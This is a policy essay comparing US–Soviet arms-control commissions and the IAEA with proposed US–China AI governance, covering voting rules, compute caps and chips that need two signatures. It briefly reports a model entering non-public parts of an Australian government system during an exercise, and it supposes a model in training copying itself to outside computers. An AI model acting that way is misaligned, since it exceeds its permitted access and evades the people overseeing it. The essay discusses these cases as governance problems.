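The two governments in the SCC relied on their own intelligence, but the IAEA Board can draw on staff who are forbidden to take instructions from any government. Their samples and reports gave the Board a common set of facts, so a country such as Ghana or Peru could judge Iran without trusting American intelligence. This doesn't guarantee that every government will accept the result. Iran's ambassador said the 2026 resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality.

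Under the test-ban treaty, neutral staff would collect and analyse data but could not judge whether a state had complied. An agency that needed both American and Chinese consent could employ staff on the same terms. The two governments would then have shared evidence and draw their own conclusions from it.

**Legitimacy.** A finding backed by countries from several regions is harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation. Voting by many also gives other states a say in rules that affect them, which an agreement between two powers does not. But a vote does not settle a disagreement about who has the right to decide. China and Russia took part in the IAEA's vote and still rejected the result.

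The US–Soviet commissions could oversee only states that had joined their treaties. The IAEA can inspect any country that has accepted safeguards. A US–China commission might agree on rules for third countries, but to apply them it would need those countries' consent or some form of pressure, such as withholding chips.

### Where the comparison is unfair

The IAEA mostly judges states much weaker than the leading members of its Board, while the US–Soviet commissions dealt with the two strongest military powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. We therefore can't use Iran's treatment to predict how the Board would treat the United States or China in a serious dispute over their own weapons. Either country could veto action in the Security Council, and few governments would want to confront them outside it.

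Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained about this imbalance in September 2026. He said Iran's opponents had attacked inspected nuclear sites and then used the resulting disruption to justify a resolution against Iran. His complaint shows how a voting body's rules can affect strong and weak states differently, though it doesn't excuse Iran's earlier failure to explain the uranium traces.

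The votes against Russia over Syria are a better test because they went against a great power that was trying to stop an investigation, but they concerned attacks in another country. The nearest bilateral case is probably something like Krasnoyarsk, where the accused government had to destroy its own radar. No universal organization seems to have outvoted a superpower over its main weapons and then gotten it to change its behavior.

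The evidence also differed. American satellites could photograph Soviet silos and radars, whereas finding the uranium traces in Iran required inspectors on the ground. Giving the IAEA Board a two-country veto or the SCC a third vote would not have made uranium easier to detect or revealed what was inside a closed building.

Judging either model by its famous disputes, such as those over Iran or the SS-19, is also a problem because ordinary successes attract less attention. The IAEA inspects many countries without needing a vote on their compliance, and the commissions settled hundreds of details about dismantling and measuring missiles.

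The commissions are the closer precedent for a dispute between the United States and China over each other's AI systems. The IAEA is closer for checking data centres in countries that depend on American or Chinese technology. The IAEA's experience with Iran is weak evidence that China would open a data centre after losing a vote, and the SCC's record is equally weak evidence that two powers could persuade a third country to open one.

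## US–China arrangements on AI and the proposals for a joint body

The United States and China have no AI counterpart to the SCC. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but had not published a charter for either. Their new Board of Trade, which does not deal with AI, is further along and shows how the two governments run a small joint body. Researchers outside government have proposed arrangements ranging from informal technical exchanges to a treaty that would give each country a veto.

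### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments reached before the 2026 talks.

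The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the discussion drifted to politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. Asia Society thinks neither delegation came from institutions with both technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

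Talks resumed after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered trade, investment, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

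The first substantial meeting came about two months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on chips, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. The official account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treated AI as one subject within the regular trade consultations.

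Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced the results separately. The White House said they had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two agreements but called the subject artificial intelligence. The White House maintained that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

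The two names would cause trouble in a treaty, though they do little harm in a dialogue. A limit on "super intelligence" might cover far fewer systems than a limit on AI, and each government could cite its own text. The SCC's delegations avoided this problem by matching their English and Russian texts before signing.

Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a separate date, so the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November may have replaced the exchange.

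After that meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of the phrase, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to control AI. It is unclear what limit, if any, the two leaders had in mind.

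Bessent was more definite on a second point, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" at one moment and "major military actions" at another. The second commitment would be much narrower, because armed forces could use AI for thousands of small decisions without launching a major action.

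None of this binds either government. Bessent presented the incident channel as a means of communication, not a treaty. The public statements do not oblige either side to report anything, restrict any model or admit an inspector. They also give neither side the right to call a meeting, a right the SCC's founding memorandum granted in 1972. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

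### What the incident channel leaves open

The governments have not said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that what an alert would contain is also unclear.

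A recent case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Under Bessent's test of a national security event, the US government could reasonably have decided that the incident did not concern China. The Chinese government might have disagreed, since an American model had entered another government's system and could do the same in China.

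Each government can send an alert on its own, so the other cannot veto it, but both must agree on what counts as an incident. Until they do, each decides for itself what to report, which benefits whichever government would rather not report.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government might mistake the other's technical accident for an attack, and that an alert would help only if the recipient believed it.

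The Soviet precedent suggests it may be reasonable to open a channel first and settle the details later. Washington and Moscow took about five years to improve their 1971 arrangements for urgent nuclear messages, but they had a standing commission for that work. The new dialogue could serve the same purpose if it met regularly and someone were assigned to draft the rules.

### Who speaks for each government

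Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng for China. Both are senior enough to take a proposal straight to their presidents, whereas SCC commissioners generally were not. But they also run the trade negotiations, so neither could spend weeks in Geneva discussing technical procedures the way the SCC's delegations did.

Relying on one senior official, He, has already caused a delay. American and Chinese officials barely discussed AI at a G20 finance meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, around the start of September because He was not there, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*. The drafters of START's commission dealt with this problem by letting the parties meet without the commissioner or his deputy.

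Asia Society argues that both governments have a deeper problem, an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Treasury has influence with the president but little background in AI and few staff for the job. In China, the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the foreign ministry, the security services and the army share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

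A joint-agreement rule works only if each government can carry out what it agrees to. An executive order of June 2026 encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but they may decline. The government also has blunter tools, such as export controls. On 12 June it sent the AI company Anthropic an order restricting foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew one from public use. If an American delegate promised to hold back a model, the government could probably keep that promise, but it might have to improvise the legal means.

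The US–Soviet commissions had an easier task in this respect because each government owned the missiles it was negotiating about. Each side in the AI dialogue will presumably also need something like the working group in Washington that reviewed compliance questions for the SCC.

### The Board of Trade

Trump and Xi chartered the Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in May 2026. According to the White House, the Board of Trade lets the two governments "manage bilateral trade across non-sensitive goods", and the Board of Investment is a forum for discussion. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the Board of Trade began operating in the week of Xi's September visit. The board first met on 13 November, by video link.

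At that meeting, the two sides discussed tariffs, farm trade and a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). Negotiators had agreed on the outline of the cuts in September. Tariffs on about 90 percent of the products would fall to the standard rates each country charges most of its trading partners.

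Neither government has published a voting rule for the board. Like the SCC, the board has only two members and hardly needs one. Each government sets its own tariffs, so a reciprocal cut requires both to act. If they cannot agree on the list of goods, the existing tariffs stay, which suits whichever side cares less about lowering them.

So far the board has finished nothing and has only prepared decisions for the leaders to make. American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that the board would have no agreements to announce there. The final decision on the tariff cuts now seems to fall to Trump and Xi in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

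The board first met six months after its charter. The SCC took five months, so this is a fairly normal pace for a two-country body. A US–China commission on AI might take about as long to hold its first meeting, even after the presidents had agreed to create it. At the recent pace of AI development, the leading companies could release new models in that time.

The board's narrow mandate has probably helped it. Three days after its first meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chips fall outside the board's work because they are sensitive goods, and the dispute did not stop the two presidents from praising progress on trade that week. An AI commission would have trouble finding equally harmless subjects, since even a method for testing models can be secret. The benchmark that American agencies are developing under the June order is classified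 because publishing it could reveal what they know about offensive and defensive hacking.

Having the same officials run both sets of talks also tempts them to trade concessions in one for concessions in the other. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against letting China buy better chips in return for restricting its open-source models. Graybeal regretted a similar linkage in the SCC's dispute over silo shelters. But completely separating the two subjects may be unrealistic when He and Bessent handle both in the same meetings.

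### A draft treaty with a veto for each power

The most detailed proposal for a joint body is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

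An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would adopt the budget, set policy, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. Unlike the US–Soviet charters, the draft states explicitly that every proactive decision of the council requires consensus. Each member may also veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that board has a veto.

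The limits apply to training runs and depend on how much computing each one uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception |

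The draft's upper limit would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

To enforce these limits, countries would have to declare any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s and open it to monitoring. This threshold is low enough that someone with a smaller, undeclared cluster could break the rules only very slowly. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

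Runs in the middle band would be blocked by default. An American company planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need a signature from a Chinese inspector at its data centre, and a Chinese company would need one from an American inspector. This veto goes much further than the one in the US–Soviet commissions, which neither side could use to stop the other from building a weapon the treaty allowed.

Once a run has started, the default is instead for it to continue. The technical body could order a pause if monitoring turned up worrying behaviour, but either council member can veto its decisions. On a plain reading, the government whose company was running the model could therefore cancel the order. The council also approves inspections by consensus, so either power could seemingly block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by letting both governments keep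 gathering their own intelligence.

The consensus rule also favours looser limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The head of the technical body could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

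The draft would restrict research on better algorithms to slow this erosion. That might work, but the restriction is probably the hardest part to verify, because research needs far less equipment than training. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Other countries could join, but they would start without a vote on the council. The two powers could invite some of them to take part in its debates. A medium-sized training run in India would need American and Chinese approval, but India would have no say over a run in California. Scher and colleagues expect most states to accept this because the two powers could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, or punish them with sanctions. The proposal allows for more council members, though each would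 add another veto.

They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. Bessent's comments support this assessment. On 8 September he rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

### Proposals that ask for less

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that US and Chinese officials and technical experts meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The first topics would be hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would not make joint decisions, and neither side's precautions would depend on what the other did. They would not seek a treaty or even shared norms.

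Under this proposal, neither government could veto the other's precautions, because no precaution would need a joint decision. Either could still hold back information. The approach fits what the governments have agreed so far, and it could build the working contacts that the Geneva talks lacked. But it does nothing about a risk that both governments recognize but neither will reduce alone for fear of falling behind.

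Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) addresses that problem directly. This report from a left-leaning American think tank appeared shortly before the September talks. It recommended that the two governments:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- define a "genuine security threat" that would call for slower development;
- form a working group on how to slow down;
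- declare that research on controlling AI should be public;
- issue a joint statement by the two presidents.

At the September summit, the two governments agreed on the first of these, the telephone, but did not publicly define its purpose. They also issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms. CCTV asked Washington to distinguish real dangers from mere competition, and to show first that any rules would bind American companies too, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, citing state investigations and an Illinois law that will require audits from January 2028. This seems optimistic, because a future audit requirement in one state falls short of a federal commitment.

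Both governments would have to agree on what counts as a threat, and the report warns that either side could always find a reason to refuse. It recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Publishing safety research would not require agreement. The report argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not do the same, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer.

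Asia Society expects the US and Chinese governments to have an arrangement with several connected layers after one or two years of work. Technical bodies would exchange evaluation methods, and national security officials and diplomats would supervise them. The governments would also agree on a few limited measures, probably starting with measures on hacking and biological weapons. The US–Soviet commissions similarly divided the work between experts and commissioners.

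| Proposal | Whose consent it requires | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Both powers', for council decisions and for training runs above 10²² FLOP | The council does not act, and the training run does not start |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Neither's; each decides what to share | Each government takes its own precautions |
| Center for American Progress | Both powers', for a definition of a threat and for joint statements | No shared threshold, though either may publish safety research |
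| Asia Society | Both powers', for any agreed measure | Technical exchanges could continue |

Only Scher and colleagues write a mutual veto into a charter. In the other proposals, each government would have a veto because only two are negotiating, as was the case in the SCC.

Chinese scholars have also favoured limited cooperation. The newsletter article on the May agreement summarizes several of their views, which are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". A joint-agreement rule would meet her condition,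 since neither government could impose its rules on the other.

### The universal alternative

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts from many countries to assess AI, and an annual Global Dialogue in which all member governments can discuss how to manage it. Neither can set binding limits, but the panel could give a US–China commission evidence that does not come from either country's intelligence services.

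China has also founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At its launch in 2026, Xi called for openness and said AI should always remain under human control. The Center for American Progress sees the organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain. China has also been building support through AI partnerships, which it formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

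The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the new dialogue with China but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the bilateral talks separate from both the Chinese organization and a US-led coalition that the G7 countries have discussed. They would let the talks grow into a wider network of specialists, but not into a regulator.

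China's position is less clear. Xi has expressed some openness to global cooperation, and Cai argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. But in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, maintained that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system. These views are compatible if the two countries lead and others have a real say, but they imply different answers about who should hold a veto.

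An AI agency built around the two powers would therefore face objections from both. A mutual veto would answer part of Kratsios's complaint, because the agency could not adopt a rule that Washington opposed. It would not address Cai's, because countries outside the club would be bound by rules that only two governments could block.

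## Dividing an AI agency's decisions between one power, both powers and a wider vote

An AI agency could use different voting rules for different decisions. It could let one government send a warning alone, require both Washington and Beijing to approve a very large training run, and leave the admission of new members to a wider vote. The right rule for each decision depends mostly on what happens by default when there is no agreement, and the defaults that suited missiles will not always suit AI.

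### How AI differs from missiles

The US and Soviet governments owned the weapons they were limiting, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models. Asia Society calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. An American or Chinese delegate would therefore be making promises on behalf of companies that might oppose them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to lobby against limits as they grow richer. These companies also employ many of the experts whom a delegation would need. Governments do have some expertise. Since April 2024, for example, the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting.

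AI also changes faster. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, it would more than double between meetings of a commission that, like the SCC, met twice a year.

A finished model is easy to copy. Barnett puts the size of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. American satellites could confirm that a Soviet silo had been dismantled, but nobody has a comparable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Ordinary training also creates many copies.

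Finally, satellites can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to find. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile either, so the START inspections are a useful precedent. But inspectors at a data centre would also need reliable instruments for checking what the chips were doing.

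These differences make it especially important to set the right default before training starts. A company can start a wrongly delayed run a month later, but a commission that wrongly allows a run may be unable to recall the model.

### Eight decisions

The table below shows a proposed division of decisions. No government has adopted it, and the time limits are illustrative. "The board" means a body elected by all member states, on which the United States and China would also sit.

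| Decision | Who should be able to act | Default | What goes wrong under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an incident alert | Any member | The alert goes out and the recipient must reply | If both powers had to consent, either could suppress a warning about its own companies; a vote would take too long |
| Call an urgent session | Either power | The session opens within 48 hours, by video if necessary | If both had to consent, the accused power could avoid questions |
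| Request an inspection | Either power, up to a yearly quota | The inspection goes ahead | If both had to consent, the inspected power could refuse; without a quota, a rival could hunt for trade secrets |
| Change a technical threshold | Both powers, plus the board if the change loosens a limit | The limit tightens on an agreed schedule | A fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improved; one power alone could rewrite its rival's duties |
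| Approve a large training run | Both powers above the cap; the host government below it | No run above the cap; below it, the run starts after a notice period | If both had to approve every run, each could hold up the other's companies; host approval alone would make the cap meaningless |
| Find a violation | Two-thirds of the board, without the accused state | Staff report the facts and each government draws its own conclusion | If both powers had to consent, neither would ever be in violation; one power alone could only accuse |
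| Admit a member | The board; both powers for any seat with a veto | A state that meets published conditions joins | Either power could keep out the other's partners; automatic vetoes would paralyse the agency |
| Publish a report | The agency's staff | Publication after 30 days, without protected secrets | If both powers had to consent, either could bury criticism; immediate publication would discourage states from sharing information |

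An alert is useful only if someone answers it, so the US–China incident channel could borrow deadlines from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under that treaty, a government would have to acknowledge a concern about its compliance within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that does not expose sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The sender could describe the type of incident, when it happened and whether it was over without revealing much about the model.

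The draft requires governments to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the council's approval and allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. It also requires both the inspected and the requesting government to approve the inspectors, which gives a reluctant government another chance to stall. The two sides could instead approve a list of inspectors each January, from which the requesting side would choose without further approval. A government could still refuse entry, but it would then be breaking the treaty on a definite date.

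A training run above the cap should start only if both powers agree, because a mistake could be irreversible. Below the cap, the same rule would let each government block the other's companies for commercial advantage. Those runs should instead require only advance notice of perhaps 30 days, which would give the agency enough time to check the declared size and location. Either power could ask for an inspection if something looked wrong.

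Ruling that a state has violated the treaty is the hardest decision to leave to two powers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a UN Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions, and recommends that an AI agency guard against this. In the draft treaty, the council's consensus rule would seemingly let either power block a finding against itself. A board vote would avoid this but would not force Washington or Beijing to change course, so any penalties should be ones governments can apply themselves, such as withholding chips or matching data.

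Taiwan complicates admission because it produces most of the world's AI chips, but China would almost certainly oppose its membership as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A charter should therefore allow a territory to take on a member's duties without the agency having to decide whether it is a state.

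The draft lets the head of the technical body publish details if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Either power could veto that decision. It would be safer to let each government remove specific secrets from a report, such as a model's design or a military site's location, but not the report's conclusions.

### A cap that weakens if nobody changes it

Suppose the two powers cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that the largest runs had probably passed by early 2026. Better algorithms and data then reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken *gᵗ* times as much computing when the treaty was signed, so the parties would have to divide the cap by *gᵗ* to keep it equally strict. If *g* is three, they would have to divide it by nine after two years.

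The result is very sensitive to the estimate of *g*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate from 231 language models, for which the computing needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures the yearly fall in the minimum computing needed to reach an existing level of ability.

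| Yearly gain | Equivalent size of a run at the cap after two years | Cap needed to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2.7× | 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10× | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

Progress under a cap might be slower than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the historical gain therefore probably came from developers using more computing each year, which a cap would stop. But developers could still improve their data or train smaller models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI cites an early model trained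 this way that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing.

Suppose Beijing wants to lower the cap after two years and Washington doesn't. If any change needs both countries' consent, Washington can keep the cap at 10²⁶ by refusing. If the cap instead falls threefold every year unless both agree to keep it, Beijing can lower it by withholding agreement. Changing the default therefore shifts the advantage of the veto from the side that wants more training to the side that wants caution, whichever country is on each side.

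A falling cap seems the better default if the two powers meant to limit what AI can do, because a constant cap would gradually change their bargain. But a fixed schedule for lowering the cap can also be wrong. If the real gain were only twofold a year, cutting the cap threefold each year would make it 2.25 times as strict after two years. If the real gain were tenfold a year, a run at the reduced cap after two years would still achieve about 11 times as much as the treaty originally allowed.

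The agency's staff could correct the schedule by repeating a standard training task each year and measuring how much less computing it took. The charter might let that measurement set the annual cut, within a range of twofold to tenfold, unless both powers chose another figure. Companies would probably keep their best methods secret, so the measurement would tend to be too low.

The automatic cuts should also have a floor. If the cap fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four years. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years of running. Further cuts would make little sense until the two powers had agreed on how to monitor smaller clusters.

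A government that favours an automatic cut may also be tempted to let it happen by staying away from the meeting. The charter could postpone the cut for 90 days if one power called a session and the other, which had favoured the cut, did not attend.

### Chips that need two signatures

A joint-agreement rule normally depends on people, who can ignore it. Some researchers want to build the rule into AI chips. One attraction is that this could work even if the two governments never agree on an outside body to trust to inspect their AI programmes closely, a problem raised in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

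*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The device could report on a training run without revealing the model, or block any run above a set size.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several governments could control the rules. During assembly, the manufacturer would store each government's public key in the device. When the governments agreed on a new rule, each would sign the software update with a private key that only it holds. The device would check the signatures against the stored keys and reject the update if any were missing. With the United States and China as the only signatories, this would be a literal two-key system.

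If the governments did not trust a single design, each could supply its own security processor. Both processors would have to produce the same output, or the device would lock. Aarne and Petrie hope that using two processors would only raise the cost of the security from about 5 percent of the chip's price to about 10 percent.

A chip owner might avoid a stricter rule by never installing the update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore make each update expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a newer one would then shut down. To prevent a disagreement from disabling every chip, they suggest letting a majority of the governments extend the old rules. In a US–China system, a majority would require both governments, so either could still shut down the other's chips by withholding its signature. If one signature were enough for an extension, either power could keep outdated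 rules in force.

This choice matters more than it did for missiles, because expiring updates could let each power switch off the other's AI. The mutual veto in the US–Soviet commissions never gave either side that ability over the other's weapons. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting this for chips used in research, on the grounds that everyone has a stake in how AI develops. Chips that run existing services could fall back on a basic set of rules, although this would be very difficult to build into early versions.

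Chip monitoring is not ready for a treaty. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that it still had to move beyond prototypes and become strong enough to resist attacks by governments. Scher and colleagues think a secure version would take two to five more years to develop. Existing chips would also remain in use. A chip also cannot detect many dangerous uses, because the danger lies in what someone does with the result.

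If China found a hidden flaw that let it bypass the rules on its own chips, it could refuse to sign the repair under the two-key rule. American chips would then remain bound by limits that China no longer observed. The United States could do the same to China.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare this danger with ordinary monitoring. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, while losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating first if

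*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

*W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, a side gains from cheating only when *p* is above about 74 percent. If *W* is 2, that threshold falls to about 56 percent.

Chips that enforce the rules could raise *p*, because the other side would need time to unlock its own chips. With monitoring alone, it could respond as soon as it detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think monitoring alone would probably be more stable. They admit that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which can make cheating look less tempting than it is. Still, their comparison suggests using these chips to report on training first and letting them block it later, if at all.

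### Two powers against everyone else

A mutual veto does not stop the United States and China from loosening a rule together. Both have companies that would profit from a higher cap, and Washington and Moscow once stretched a START limit together in the case of Russia's RS-24 missile. Scher and colleagues argue that a consensus rule makes their treaty resistant to short-term pressure to relax it, but this is true only while at least one of the two countries wants to keep the limit.

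The agency could require a third approval, in addition to those of the two powers, to loosen a limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as one collective signatory. If every change needed that signatory's approval, tightening would also become harder, because the most risk-tolerant party can block a stricter limit. Its consent should therefore be required only for loosening. The two powers could still leave the treaty and write another, but they would have to do so openly. Other countries would also have some leverage, because no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

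The draft treaty is also open to the related complaint that two governments would rule countries that never chose them. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, and the other members could only make recommendations. To leave, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The same terms apply to the United States and China on paper, but nobody could easily make either comply.

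Supporters can reply that a dangerous model built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree could mean having no limit at all. This is a good reason for a few capable states to act first, but it does not justify letting them decide alone who receives safe AI systems or which smaller country has broken the rules. The board could decide those matters without weakening the cap. New duties for other members could also require approval by two-thirds of those members.

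### When there is no time to agree

Suppose monitors at a Chinese data centre see a model in training start to copy itself to outside computers. An American request to stop the run would fail if it needed Chinese consent, and so would a Chinese request to stop a run at an American site if it needed American consent.

Even under a mutual veto, the host government could stop the run itself, and it would usually have good reason to. But it might refuse if it thought the danger was exaggerated or did not want to lose time. For that case, the charter could let either power order a seven-day pause on a specific run, up to three times a year. The pause would lapse unless both agreed to extend it, so each power could impose at most 21 days of pauses on the other a year. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the last copy.

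Seven days is short enough to limit abuse but long enough for an urgent session and an inspection. The draft treaty gives the head of the technical body a similar emergency power to lower thresholds. Giving it to each government as well would be useful if the two powers had failed to appoint a head.

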